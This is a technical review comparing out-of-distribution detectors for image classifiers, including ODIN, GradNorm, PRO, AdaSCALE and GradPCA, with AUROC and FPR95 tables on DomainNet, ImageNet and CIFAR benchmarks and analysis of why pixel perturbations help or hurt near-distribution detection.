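### ODIN on photographs, sketches and doodles

None of these distance-matching or random-weight experiments includes a gradient detector. The clearest test of ODIN is in the Generalized ODIN paper, where Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet, a collection of images that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes (split A) and held out the other 172 (split B). Photographs from split B show new classes in the same style, sketches from split A show familiar classes in a new style, and sketches from split B show new classes in a new style.

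The table gives AUROC in percent for separating each set from ordinary photographs of split A. ODIN used a temperature of 1,000 and an ε chosen without OOD images. The last column shows results for the cosine version of Generalized ODIN.

| Test images | New classes? | New style? | MSP | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, B | yes | no | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, A | no | yes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
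| Sketches, B | yes | yes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, A | no | yes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, B | yes | yes | 82.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings, A | no | yes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings, B | yes | yes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

Both perturbation detectors trail MSP by about 5 points when only the classes are new, but beat it on every set with a new style. ODIN shows the same reversal between OpenOOD's near and far ImageNet sets, and here a change of style is enough to produce it.

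For new classes, switching from photographs to sketches raises ODIN's AUROC by 15.8 points and MSP's by 6.7. Switching to quick drawings, which are simple doodles, raises ODIN's by 27.0 points and MSP's by 5.4. On quick drawings, ODIN's AUROC is almost the same for familiar classes (96.4%) as for new ones (96.9%).

Hsu and colleagues counted all the sketches and drawings as images the detector should flag. If a classifier should still accept a drawing of a familiar object, ODIN's 96.4% is a failure, because it measures how reliably ODIN ranks such drawings as less familiar than photographs.

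ODIN has a lower AUROC than MSP on new photographs, but the two perform almost identically when each is set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. At that setting, ODIN rejects 15.4% of the new photographs and MSP rejects 15.3%, which makes both nearly useless. The difference in AUROC must come from other thresholds.

This experiment doesn't separate ODIN's perturbation from its temperature, so it can't show that the pixel gradient causes the sensitivity to style. It does show that closeness in meaning isn't necessary for the reversal, because Hsu and colleagues divided the classes by index number and didn't seek out classes that look alike.

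### ODIN on restyled ImageNet classes

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran a similar comparison at a larger scale. They tested a ResNet-50 on altered images of ImageNet classes and on the easy and hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which contain new classes from ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs.

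| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB easy | SSB hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| MaxLogit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |
| ODIN | 63.69 | 85.62 | 74.56 | 75.27 |

ODIN flags restyled objects in ImageNet-R more readily than new classes, by 10 to 11 points. MSP flags restyled objects about as readily as the easy new classes. But MaxLogit and the energy score respond to ImageNet-R even more strongly than ODIN does, so this sensitivity doesn't require a gradient.

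Detection also depends on how the images are altered. ODIN is slightly less likely than MSP to flag the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C, and it detects them less well than it detects new classes. It would therefore be wrong to call ODIN sensitive to covariate shift in general.

The strangest result is that ODIN does slightly worse on the easy classes than on the hard ones. The easy classes are further from ImageNet-1K in the WordNet tree, and the other three detectors do about 5 points better on them. The split can't be the whole explanation, since it works as intended for MSP.

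Wang and colleagues attribute ODIN's general instability to its need for a carefully tuned perturbation size. ODIN is sensitive to the feature norm at its usual high temperature, although they class it among the scores that aren't, in contrast to MaxLogit and the energy score. Apart from the layer's constant terms, doubling every feature doubles the average logit gap, just as it doubles the top logit in MaxLogit.

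The perturbation is therefore the more likely cause. Without it, ODIN at a high temperature should behave much like MaxLogit, which scores 80.28% on the easy classes, but ODIN scores 5.7 points less. The perturbation would produce this loss if it raised the scores of the easy new classes at least as much as those of familiar images. A run with the temperature alone would test this, but Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tables don't include one.

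The result also depends on training. The same reversal appears when the ResNet-50 is trained with ARPL, a loss that pushes each class away from learned "reciprocal points". ODIN then scores 68.72% on the easy classes and 71.23% on the hard ones. The reversal disappears with Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of extra images. When those images are scenes, ODIN scores 81.75% on the easy classes and 70.87% on the hard ones. On fine-grained tests with birds, cars and aircraft, ODIN also scores 10 to 12 points higher on the easy classes, as expected. Long and colleagues likewise found that ODIN improves with semantic distance almost as fast as MSP.

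The numbers are slightly in doubt because the pair 74.56 and 75.27 appears again in the paper's appendix, as MSP's result on a DenseNet-121 trained with ARPL. Every DenseNet figure in that table matches a ResNet-50 figure elsewhere, so the copying error is probably in the DenseNet table. The similar reversal with ARPL also makes a misprint in the ODIN result less likely.

### Early layers and late layers

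Style and class may affect detectors differently because they change activations in different parts of the network. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four blocks. Images from the other six classes gave nearly the same activations as images from the four training classes in early blocks, and differed only in later ones. This makes sense because early layers respond to edges and textures, which photographs from one collection share.

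Some far-OOD sets showed the opposite pattern. House numbers from SVHN produced very different activations in the early layers but more similar ones in later layers. A detector that could use the early layers would therefore gain much more evidence of a style change than of a new class.

ODIN's pixel gradient passes through every layer, so it could in principle pick up that clue. GradNorm's standard version can't do so directly, because it uses only the last layer. If differences in the early layers explained GradNorm's success on far sets, gradients from those layers should have worked better, but Huang and colleagues found they worked worse.

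The activation experiment is only suggestive for ImageNet. It used a small network with four training classes, and it compared the largest activation in each block rather than gradients.

### GradNorm with restyled images counted as familiar

Full-spectrum evaluation is the most direct test of GradNorm. Zhang and colleagues kept the OOD sets the same but added altered images of the training classes, which the detector should accept. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. A detector that relies on style should now do much worse, because it will reject many of the added images.

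Nearly every detector did much worse, and most lost over 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. But GradNorm lost less than MSP.

AUROC averages over familiar images, so it is possible to work out the result for the altered images alone. The test has 45,000 ordinary familiar images and 50,000 altered ones, which gives

AUROC_full = (45/95) · AUROC_ordinary + (50/95) · AUROC_altered.

The last row of the table comes from solving this equation for the altered images.

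| Familiar images | MSP near | GradNorm near | MSP far | GradNorm far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 76.02 | 72.96 | 85.23 | 90.25 |
| Ordinary and altered | 60.79 | 62.70 | 72.32 | 83.49 |
| Altered only (calculated) | 47.1 | 53.5 | 60.7 | 77.4 |

On the near sets, adding altered images lowers MSP's score by 15.2 points and GradNorm's by 10.3, which puts GradNorm ahead. But GradNorm is still barely better than chance, and MSP ranks an altered familiar image as less familiar than a new class slightly more than half the time.

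The far sets give stronger evidence against the style hypothesis. On these sets, GradNorm's lead over MSP grows from 5.0 points on ordinary images to 16.7 on altered ones, such as cartoons and embroidery of familiar objects. If GradNorm rejected plants and textures just because they look different from ImageNet photographs, it should also reject the altered images, and its lead should shrink. GradNorm usually ranks a cartoon of a known object as more familiar than a plant or a texture.

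GradNorm could still be responding to something narrower than style. Long and colleagues suggest that it responds to low-level features and to the number of objects in an image. These differ between a cartoon dog, which is a single object with a clear outline, and a swatch of stripes, which contains no object. If they are right, "covariate shift" is too broad a description of what GradNorm detects.

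SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, has nearly the same full-spectrum results as GradNorm, at 61.21% near and 83.04% far. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. All these figures come from ResNet-50s and may not carry over to other networks, because GradNorm's behaviour varies so much across them.

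GradNorm does better on the near sets when the classifier is less sensitive to image alterations. With a ResNet-50 trained on AugMix's altered images, GradNorm's full-spectrum AUROC on these sets rises by 4.4 points to 67.10%, while MSP's rises by 2.4 points to 63.14%. On the far sets, however, GradNorm's AUROC falls by 2.2 points while MSP's rises by 2.3.

Rejecting altered images might be defensible if the classifier gets them wrong. The ResNet-50's accuracy is 76.18% on ordinary images and 54.35% on the full mixture, which by the same calculation means about 35% on the altered images. Yang and colleagues tested this defence by scoring detectors on whether they accept the images the network classifies correctly and reject all others. MSP still did best. With ImageNet-R as the familiar set and ImageNet-OOD as the new one, its average AUROC was 76.1%, against 68.9% for MaxLogit and 67.1%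 for ViM. With ordinary ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, MSP scored 86.8%, ODIN with its perturbation 83.5%, and GradNorm 72.2%. Catching the classifier's mistakes is therefore not a good reason to prefer ODIN or GradNorm.

### A different source can still be hard

The hypothesis can also be tested on OpenOOD's two near-distribution sets. SSB-hard comes from the same collection as the training images, while NINCO's images come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues point out that a change of source can introduce hidden covariate shifts that detectors can exploit. A detector that relies on such shifts should therefore perform better relative to MSP on NINCO than on SSB-hard.

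In Shin and Kim's results, GradNorm trails MSP by 5.9 points on NINCO but hardly at all on SSB-hard, and ODIN also falls further behind on NINCO. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the detectors responded mainly to style, because NINCO is the benchmark with a change of image source. GradNorm's deficit is also hard to attribute to source, because it is almost as large (5.4 points) on ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same collection as SSB-hard. Vaze and colleagues chose SSB-hard's classes without using images, so some of its photographs may show familiar objects, which complicates the SSB-hard result. The comparison between NINCO and ImageNet-OOD is safer, because researchers checked both by hand.

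Images from different sources can still look alike. For example, a wildlife photograph from iNaturalist, the source of much of NINCO, can closely resemble one from ImageNet.

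## Can a different perturbation or gradient signal improve near-distribution detection?

Isolating the effect of ODIN's perturbation requires a version of ODIN without the pixel step. At a high temperature, that version ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is

m(x) = (C/(C − 1)) · (top logit − mean of all logits).

If the mean logit is about the same for every image, this ranking matches MaxLogit's, which uses only the top logit. Ordinary training tends to keep the mean logit stable. One step of gradient descent on the usual loss changes the last-layer weights of class c in proportion to (p_c − y_c) · h, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These changes sum to zero across classes, so the average weight stays near its small starting value. Liang and colleagues, who proposed an average-gap detector in 2025, also observed that familiar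 and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits. MaxLogit therefore reasonably approximates ODIN without its perturbation.

### What ODIN's perturbation adds

The table compares the two detectors on the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. It gives ODIN's AUROC minus MaxLogit's, in points.

| Benchmark | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −4.65 | −3.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.15 | −0.39 |
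| ImageNet-200 | −2.63 | +0.60 |
| ImageNet-1K | −1.71 | −0.10 |

ODIN does worse than MaxLogit on all four near groups, and its deficit is always larger there than on the far group. On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit beats MSP by 4.3 points on the far sets without using any gradient, so ODIN's similar lead over MSP there probably comes from the temperature. On the near sets, MaxLogit beats MSP by 0.4 points but ODIN trails MSP by 1.3, so the perturbation probably causes ODIN's deficit.

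The near-OOD loss also appears on other ResNet-50s. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested three trained on artificially altered or mixed images in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ODIN scored 1.5 to 4.0 points below MaxLogit on the near sets. On the far sets, it ranged from 4.8 points below MaxLogit to 0.2 points above.

The direct test on ImageNet-OOD only partly agrees. The perturbation hurt detection there too, but it hurt slightly more on OpenImage-O than on the new classes from ImageNet's own source.

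Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in near-OOD detection performance to the direction of ODIN's step, which raises confidence. A familiar image often has a top probability close to 1, so the step can raise it only slightly, by at most 0.01 for an image at 0.99. A near-OOD image with a moderately high probability, such as 0.70, can gain up to 0.30, and the step can turn it into a confident mistake.

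This ceiling exists at a temperature of 1 but largely disappears at the high temperatures ODIN normally uses. The gradient of the log-probability of the top class ŷ is

∇_x log p_ŷ = (1/T) · Σ_k p_k · ∇_x(o_ŷ − o_k), summed over the other classes.

The weights p_k in this sum add up to 1 − p_ŷ. At T = 1, they total 0.01 for the first image and 0.30 for the second, so the confident image usually has a much smaller gradient. At T = 1,000, every p_k is close to 1/C, so the weights have about the same total for both images. If ODIN's step still favours unfamiliar images at that temperature, it must be because their logit gaps are more sensitive to pixel changes.

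### Lowering the score instead

Chen and colleagues built their detector, PRO (Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection), on the assumption that unfamiliar images do respond more strongly. PRO looks for a nearby version of the image on which the classifier is less confident, and uses the lowest score it finds. It can start from any score g that is higher for familiar images, such as MSP:

1. Compute the score g(x_0) of the original image x_0 and record it.
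2. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score: x_{t+1} = x_t − ε · sign(∇_x g(x_t)).
3. Compute and record the score of the changed image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K changes, then use the lowest recorded score.

Taking the minimum score across steps helps because a step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised the scores of many unfamiliar images, even though the gradient direction should have lowered them. Suppose a familiar image has successive scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and an unfamiliar one has 0.92, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.74. The original scores rank the two images wrongly. The minimums, 0.87 and 0.71, rank them correctly, and the unfamiliar image's rise on the last step doesn't change its minimum.

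For a single small step, PRO reverses the sign of ODIN's perturbation, so it subtracts roughly ε times the gradient's L1 norm from the score instead of adding it. PRO's step therefore helps if unfamiliar images have larger gradients than familiar ones, and hurts if they have smaller ones. The ODIN paper reported larger gradients for familiar images, while Chen and colleagues reported larger score changes for unfamiliar ones.

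The table compares the two directions using results on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks. It uses MaxLogit as the version without a perturbation and, for PRO, the variant that starts from temperature-scaled MSP. Chen and colleagues list example settings for this variant of a temperature of 1,000 and five steps of 0.001. AUROC is in percent, with the change from MaxLogit in brackets.

| Unfamiliar images | MaxLogit | ODIN (step up) | PRO (steps down) |
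|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.31 | 82.18 (−4.1) | 88.94 (+2.6) |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.72 | 83.55 (−5.2) | 91.31 (+2.6) |
| MNIST (far) | 94.15 | 95.24 (+1.1) | 93.41 (−0.7) |
| SVHN (far) | 91.69 | 84.58 (−7.1) | 93.96 (+2.3) |
| Textures (far) | 89.41 | 86.94 (−2.5) | 90.02 (+0.6) |
| Places365 (far) | 89.14 | 85.07 (−4.1) | 91.22 (+2.1) |

On each of the six sets, perturbing the image in one direction improves detection and perturbing it in the opposite direction worsens it, as the first-order argument predicts. This suggests that the pixel gradient carries information about familiarity on these networks. ODIN perturbs in the harmful direction on five of the six sets. If both detectors ran at a high temperature, the ceiling on probabilities can't explain this.

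The table also shows that the right perturbation direction doesn't depend on whether a set is near or far. ODIN's largest loss is on house numbers (SVHN), a far set, and its only gain is on handwritten digits (MNIST). A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect would do better with PRO on most, but not all, of these sets.

### PRO's results on CIFAR-10

PRO works best with GEN, an entropy-like score that measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability across classes. The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects.

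| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.08 | 87.19 |
| ODIN | 77.00 | 82.18 |
| GEN | 58.75 | 87.21 |
| PRO with MSP | 38.22 | 88.18 |
| PRO with GEN | 37.38 | 89.50 |
| KNN | 37.64 | 89.73 |

PRO's perturbation lowers GEN's FPR95 by 21 points but raises its AUROC by only 2.3. FPR95 depends on the threshold needed to reject 95% of the unfamiliar images, which is set by the unfamiliar images with the highest confidence scores. PRO lowers many of those scores, so the threshold can be lower and fewer familiar images are rejected. AUROC changes less because it gives equal weight to every pair of familiar and unfamiliar images.

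PRO with GEN averages 90.70% AUROC over the two near sets, about the same as the 90.64% of KNN, the strongest detector without a gradient in this comparison. PRO doesn't need the stored training features that KNN uses, but it has to run the network several times for each image. It improves on plain GEN by 2.5 points on the near sets and 1.0 on the far ones, whereas ODIN's perturbation usually does more harm on near sets than on far ones.

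A more robust network improves the result further. Chen and colleagues expected this because adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to fool it, should keep perturbations from lowering the scores of familiar images much. They prove that if the average worst-case training loss on familiar images is below E, and the network's top class is the correct one, then the average MSP after the worst perturbation is above exp(−E). If E is 0.2, for example, the average MSP stays above about 0.82. The proof gives no lower bound for unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that their scores will fall.

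With the LRR network, PRO with GEN reaches an FPR95 of 29.56% and an AUROC of 91.85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.46% and 90.20% for KNN. ODIN's AUROC falls from 82.18% on the ordinary network to 77.85% on LRR. The performance gap between the two perturbation directions has widened, as expected if the network has become steadier on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

Chen and colleagues describe LRR as adversarially trained, but the other details they give don't fit that description. LRR stands for learning rate rewinding, a technique for retraining a network after removing some of its weights, and the model comes from research on compressing networks. Chen and colleagues chose it from a list of models that withstand common corruptions, such as blur and noise. A network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to perturbations designed to fool it, so the proof about worst-case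 loss may not apply to LRR. The result supports pairing PRO with a corruption-resistant network, but it is weak evidence that adversarial training helps.

A good choice of network can provide some of the improvement without PRO, and PRO may then add little. On LRR-CARD-Deck, a related group of compressed networks that vote together, plain MSP has an FPR95 of 27.76% and an AUROC of 91.72% on the same test. PRO with GEN raises AUROC to 92.37% but also raises FPR95 to 29.57%. On a ResNeXt trained with AugMix's altered images, GEN has an AUROC of 92.13% without PRO and 92.12% with it.

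### Why the gains shrink on larger problems

The next table gives near-OOD AUROC with and without PRO on the standard OpenOOD networks.

| Training data | MSP | PRO with MSP | GEN | PRO with GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

PRO still improves MSP by almost a point on ImageNet-1K, but it no longer improves GEN. Its best version there uses entropy and scores 77.66%, up from 77.38% for entropy alone. ASH, which needs no perturbation, scores 78.17%. The temperature-scaled version of PRO is listed with one step of 0.00001 on ImageNet and five steps of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, so tuning left almost no perturbation on ImageNet.

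Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to familiar images becoming more fragile as the number of classes grows. They applied the same perturbation, with an ε of 0.001, to networks of different scales. The scores of familiar images barely moved on CIFAR-10 but fell more on networks with more classes, and on ImageNet a sizeable share of familiar images lost a lot of confidence. When this happens, PRO lowers the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it separates them only slightly better.

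The number of classes may not be the only cause. An ImageNet classifier usually receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR's 32 by 32. The effect of a small step is ε times a sum over these values, so the same ε can produce a much larger change. But image size can't explain the decline between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size.

### AdaSCALE: measuring how far the features move

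A newer detector, *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025), changes a few pixels without trying to raise or lower the classifier's confidence, then measures how much the network's strongest features shift. Regmi found that these features tend to shift more for unfamiliar images.

AdaSCALE builds on SCALE, a successor to ASH that keeps all the features instead of setting most of them to zero. SCALE computes the ratio

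r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above the p-th percentile),

multiplies every feature by exp(r) and then computes the energy score. A higher percentile leaves fewer features in the denominator, so r is larger and the image looks more familiar. SCALE uses the same percentile for every image, while AdaSCALE sets it separately for each one:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the pixels, and select the 5% of pixel values with the smallest gradients.
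2. Change those values by 0.5, on the network's normalised pixel scale, and run the changed image through the network.
3. Add up the absolute changes in the 1% of features that were largest for the original image. This sum is the activation shift, Q.
4. Compute Q′ = 10 · Q + C_o, where C_o is the sum of the largest 5% of features after the change. C_o tends to be higher for familiar images, and it keeps Q from dominating the final score.
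5. Find F, the share of a small sample of familiar images whose Q′ is no higher than this image's.
6. Set the percentile to p = p_min + (1 − F) · (p_max − p_min), then scale the original features as SCALE does.

On a ResNet-50, p ranges from 80 to 85. Suppose an image's features add up to 100, the top 20% add up to 50, and the top 15% add up to 42. If the features barely moved, p is close to 85, r is 2.38 and AdaSCALE multiplies the features by 10.8. If they moved a lot, p is close to 80, r is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4. SCALE's fixed percentile on this network is 85, so AdaSCALE is in effect SCALE with a smaller multiplier for images with unstable features.

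AdaSCALE does much better than MSP on both of OpenOOD's near-distribution sets for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50. The far average covers iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O and a set of scenes, so it differs slightly from OpenOOD's.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Mean of the two | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.09 | 79.95 | 76.0 | 84.06 |
| ASH | 72.89 | 83.45 | 78.2 | 94.43 |
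| SCALE | 77.35 | 85.37 | 81.4 | 95.39 |
| AdaSCALE | 81.68 | 87.15 | 84.4 | 96.14 |

AdaSCALE's near-OOD mean is 8.4 points above MSP's and 3.1 points above that of SCALE, the best detector here that uses neither a gradient nor a perturbation. It is also higher than the 81.34% that Shin and Kim's PLUS reached on the same network. The gain over SCALE is smaller on the far sets (0.8 points), though SCALE has less room to improve there. Most of the near-OOD gain comes from SSB-hard, and the gain on the hand-checked NINCO is 1.8 points.

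The advantage also holds on other convolutional networks. On a ResNet-101, AdaSCALE's mean over SSB-hard and NINCO is 83.6%, compared with 81.7% for SCALE and 76.6% for MSP. On a RegNet-Y-16, its mean is 90.4%, compared with 88.5% for the energy score and 82.6% for MSP. Its far averages are still higher, at 96.0% and 95.8% respectively.

Regmi's own near-OOD averages also include ImageNet-O, images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. MSP scores only 28.60% on it, which lowers MSP's average. On these averages, AdaSCALE beats MSP on all eight ImageNet networks he tested, including a ViT-B/16 (73.14% against 68.62%) and a Swin-B (74.48% against 69.82%). Two other feature-shaping methods score about as well on these transformers. OptFS scores 72.73% on the ViT-B/16, and BFAct scores 75.28% on the Swin-B, slightly above AdaSCALE. Regmi retuned the percentile range for each network, but tuning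 only its upper end lowered the eight-network average only from 80.50% to 79.72%.

### How much of the gain comes from the perturbation?

Unlike SCALE, AdaSCALE adapts the scaling to each image, and it bases that adaptation on a perturbation. Regmi's experiments on a ResNet-50 separate the effects of these two changes. The near-distribution averages again include ImageNet-O.

| Version | Near | Far |
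|---|---|---|
| SCALE, with the same percentile for every image | 74.20 | 95.39 |
| Adaptive percentile from the original features, no perturbation | 76.23 | 95.67 |
| Full AdaSCALE | 78.98 | 96.14 |
| Activation shift Q alone, without scaling | 72.32 | 68.13 |

Adaptive scaling without a perturbation raises the near-distribution average by 2.0 points, and the full method, which includes the perturbation, raises it by another 2.8. This is much better evidence that a perturbation helps than ODIN's results are, because the two versions differ in little else.

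When used alone, the activation shift does better on the near sets than on the far ones, the opposite of most detectors on ImageNet. It trails MSP by 16 points on the far sets. The near average makes it look too strong relative to MSP, because MSP does so badly on ImageNet-O. The shift still seems to contain information that the logits and the original features lack, but it is too weak to replace them.

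The gradient contributes very little to AdaSCALE's near-distribution detection. AdaSCALE uses it to find the pixels that matter least to the prediction, but choosing 5% of the pixel values at random lowers the near-distribution average by only 0.3 points, to 78.67%. Random selection also cuts the running time from 2.91 to 1.56 times SCALE's. Choosing the most influential 5% lowers the average to 75.78%, and changing every pixel lowers it to 73.08%, below SCALE's. The useful signal comes from how the network responds to a change in a few pixels.

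AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC falls to 49.35%, about chance, when a ResNet-50 must also accept corrupted and restyled images of its training classes. The features AdaSCALE relies on may be unstable for unusual images of known objects as well as for new objects.

Its advantage is also small on CIFAR. Averaged over two networks, it beats MSP by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10's near sets and 1.1 points on CIFAR-100's. The best detectors without a perturbation come within 0.9 and 0.1 points of it, respectively.

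*DAVIS* (2026), a detector that uses the strongest activations and their variance, has an FPR95 of 14.98% with a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.03% for AdaSCALE, but AdaSCALE is 4.52 points better on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. *Catalyst* (2026) roughly ties with AdaSCALE on one benchmark (16.54% against 16.92%) and beats it by 19 points on CIFAR-100. AdaSCALE's FPR95 on ImageNet is about 18% on far sets and 59% on near ones, so a figure near 17% is little evidence of how well a detector handles near-OOD data.

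### GradPCA: using a gradient's direction

Changing the gradient signal is an alternative to changing the perturbation. GradNorm uses only the size of a gradient, and its results vary widely between networks. In another example, Chen and colleagues found that its AUROC was lower on a ResNet-50 trained with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with intricate patterns, than on the ordinary ResNet-50. The drop was 9.5 points for the near sets and 18.0 points for the far sets. MSP improved slightly on both groups.

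*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction of the gradient instead. It relies on the observation that, in trained classifiers, images of the same class tend to produce weight gradients that point in similar directions, so the gradients of familiar images lie close to a small subspace with roughly one direction per class.

GradPCA finds this subspace by computing the average gradient for each training class and applying principal component analysis, which identifies the main directions in which those averages differ. To score a new image, it computes the image's gradient, subtracts the overall average to get g, and measures how much of g lies in the subspace:

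s(x) = ‖P g‖ / ‖g‖,

where P g is the projection of g onto the subspace. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. If the subspace is the horizontal axis, a gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5 and a projection of length 3, so it scores 0.6. A gradient of (6, 8) also scores 0.6, although a method based on size would give it twice the score. This removes one source of GradNorm's instability, the direct effect of feature size.

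The table compares GradPCA with other detectors on two similar convolutional networks, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Scores are AUROC percentages averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets. GAIA and GradOrth are earlier gradient detectors. GAIA looks for abnormal patterns in gradients that estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. GradOrth, like GradPCA, projects gradients onto a subspace. DICE and Kernel PCA don't use gradients.

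| Detector | ImageNet-1K only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.51 | 61.74 |
| ODIN | 82.59 | 66.28 |
| GAIA-A | 87.85 | 47.42 |
| GradOrth | 90.34 | 66.08 |
| GradPCA | 90.22 | 82.10 |
| DICE | 91.72 | 70.58 |
| Kernel PCA | 78.65 | 78.77 |

GradPCA beats MSP by about 19 points on the first network and 20 on the second. Against the best non-gradient detector, it is 1.5 points behind on the first and 3.3 ahead on the second. GAIA and GradOrth do well on the first network, but GAIA loses 40 points on the second and GradOrth loses 24. GradNorm's performance drops similarly when the network changes. These averages can't be compared with OpenOOD's because Seleznova and colleagues used ImageNet-V2 for the familiar images.

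GradPCA is more consistent across networks than GradNorm, but this is not evidence of better near-OOD detection, because all four test sets are far-OOD, as are the digits, scenes and textures used in the CIFAR tests.

The theory behind GradPCA also doesn't guarantee that it will detect near-OOD images. Seleznova and colleagues prove that if the gradients of familiar images lie exactly in a subspace, and the gradient changes continuously with the image, then an image whose gradient has any part outside that subspace must be out-of-distribution. But an unfamiliar image can have a gradient inside the subspace, and GradPCA would then accept it. For example, an image of a fur seal that produces nearly the same gradient as one of a sea lion would get nearly the same score.
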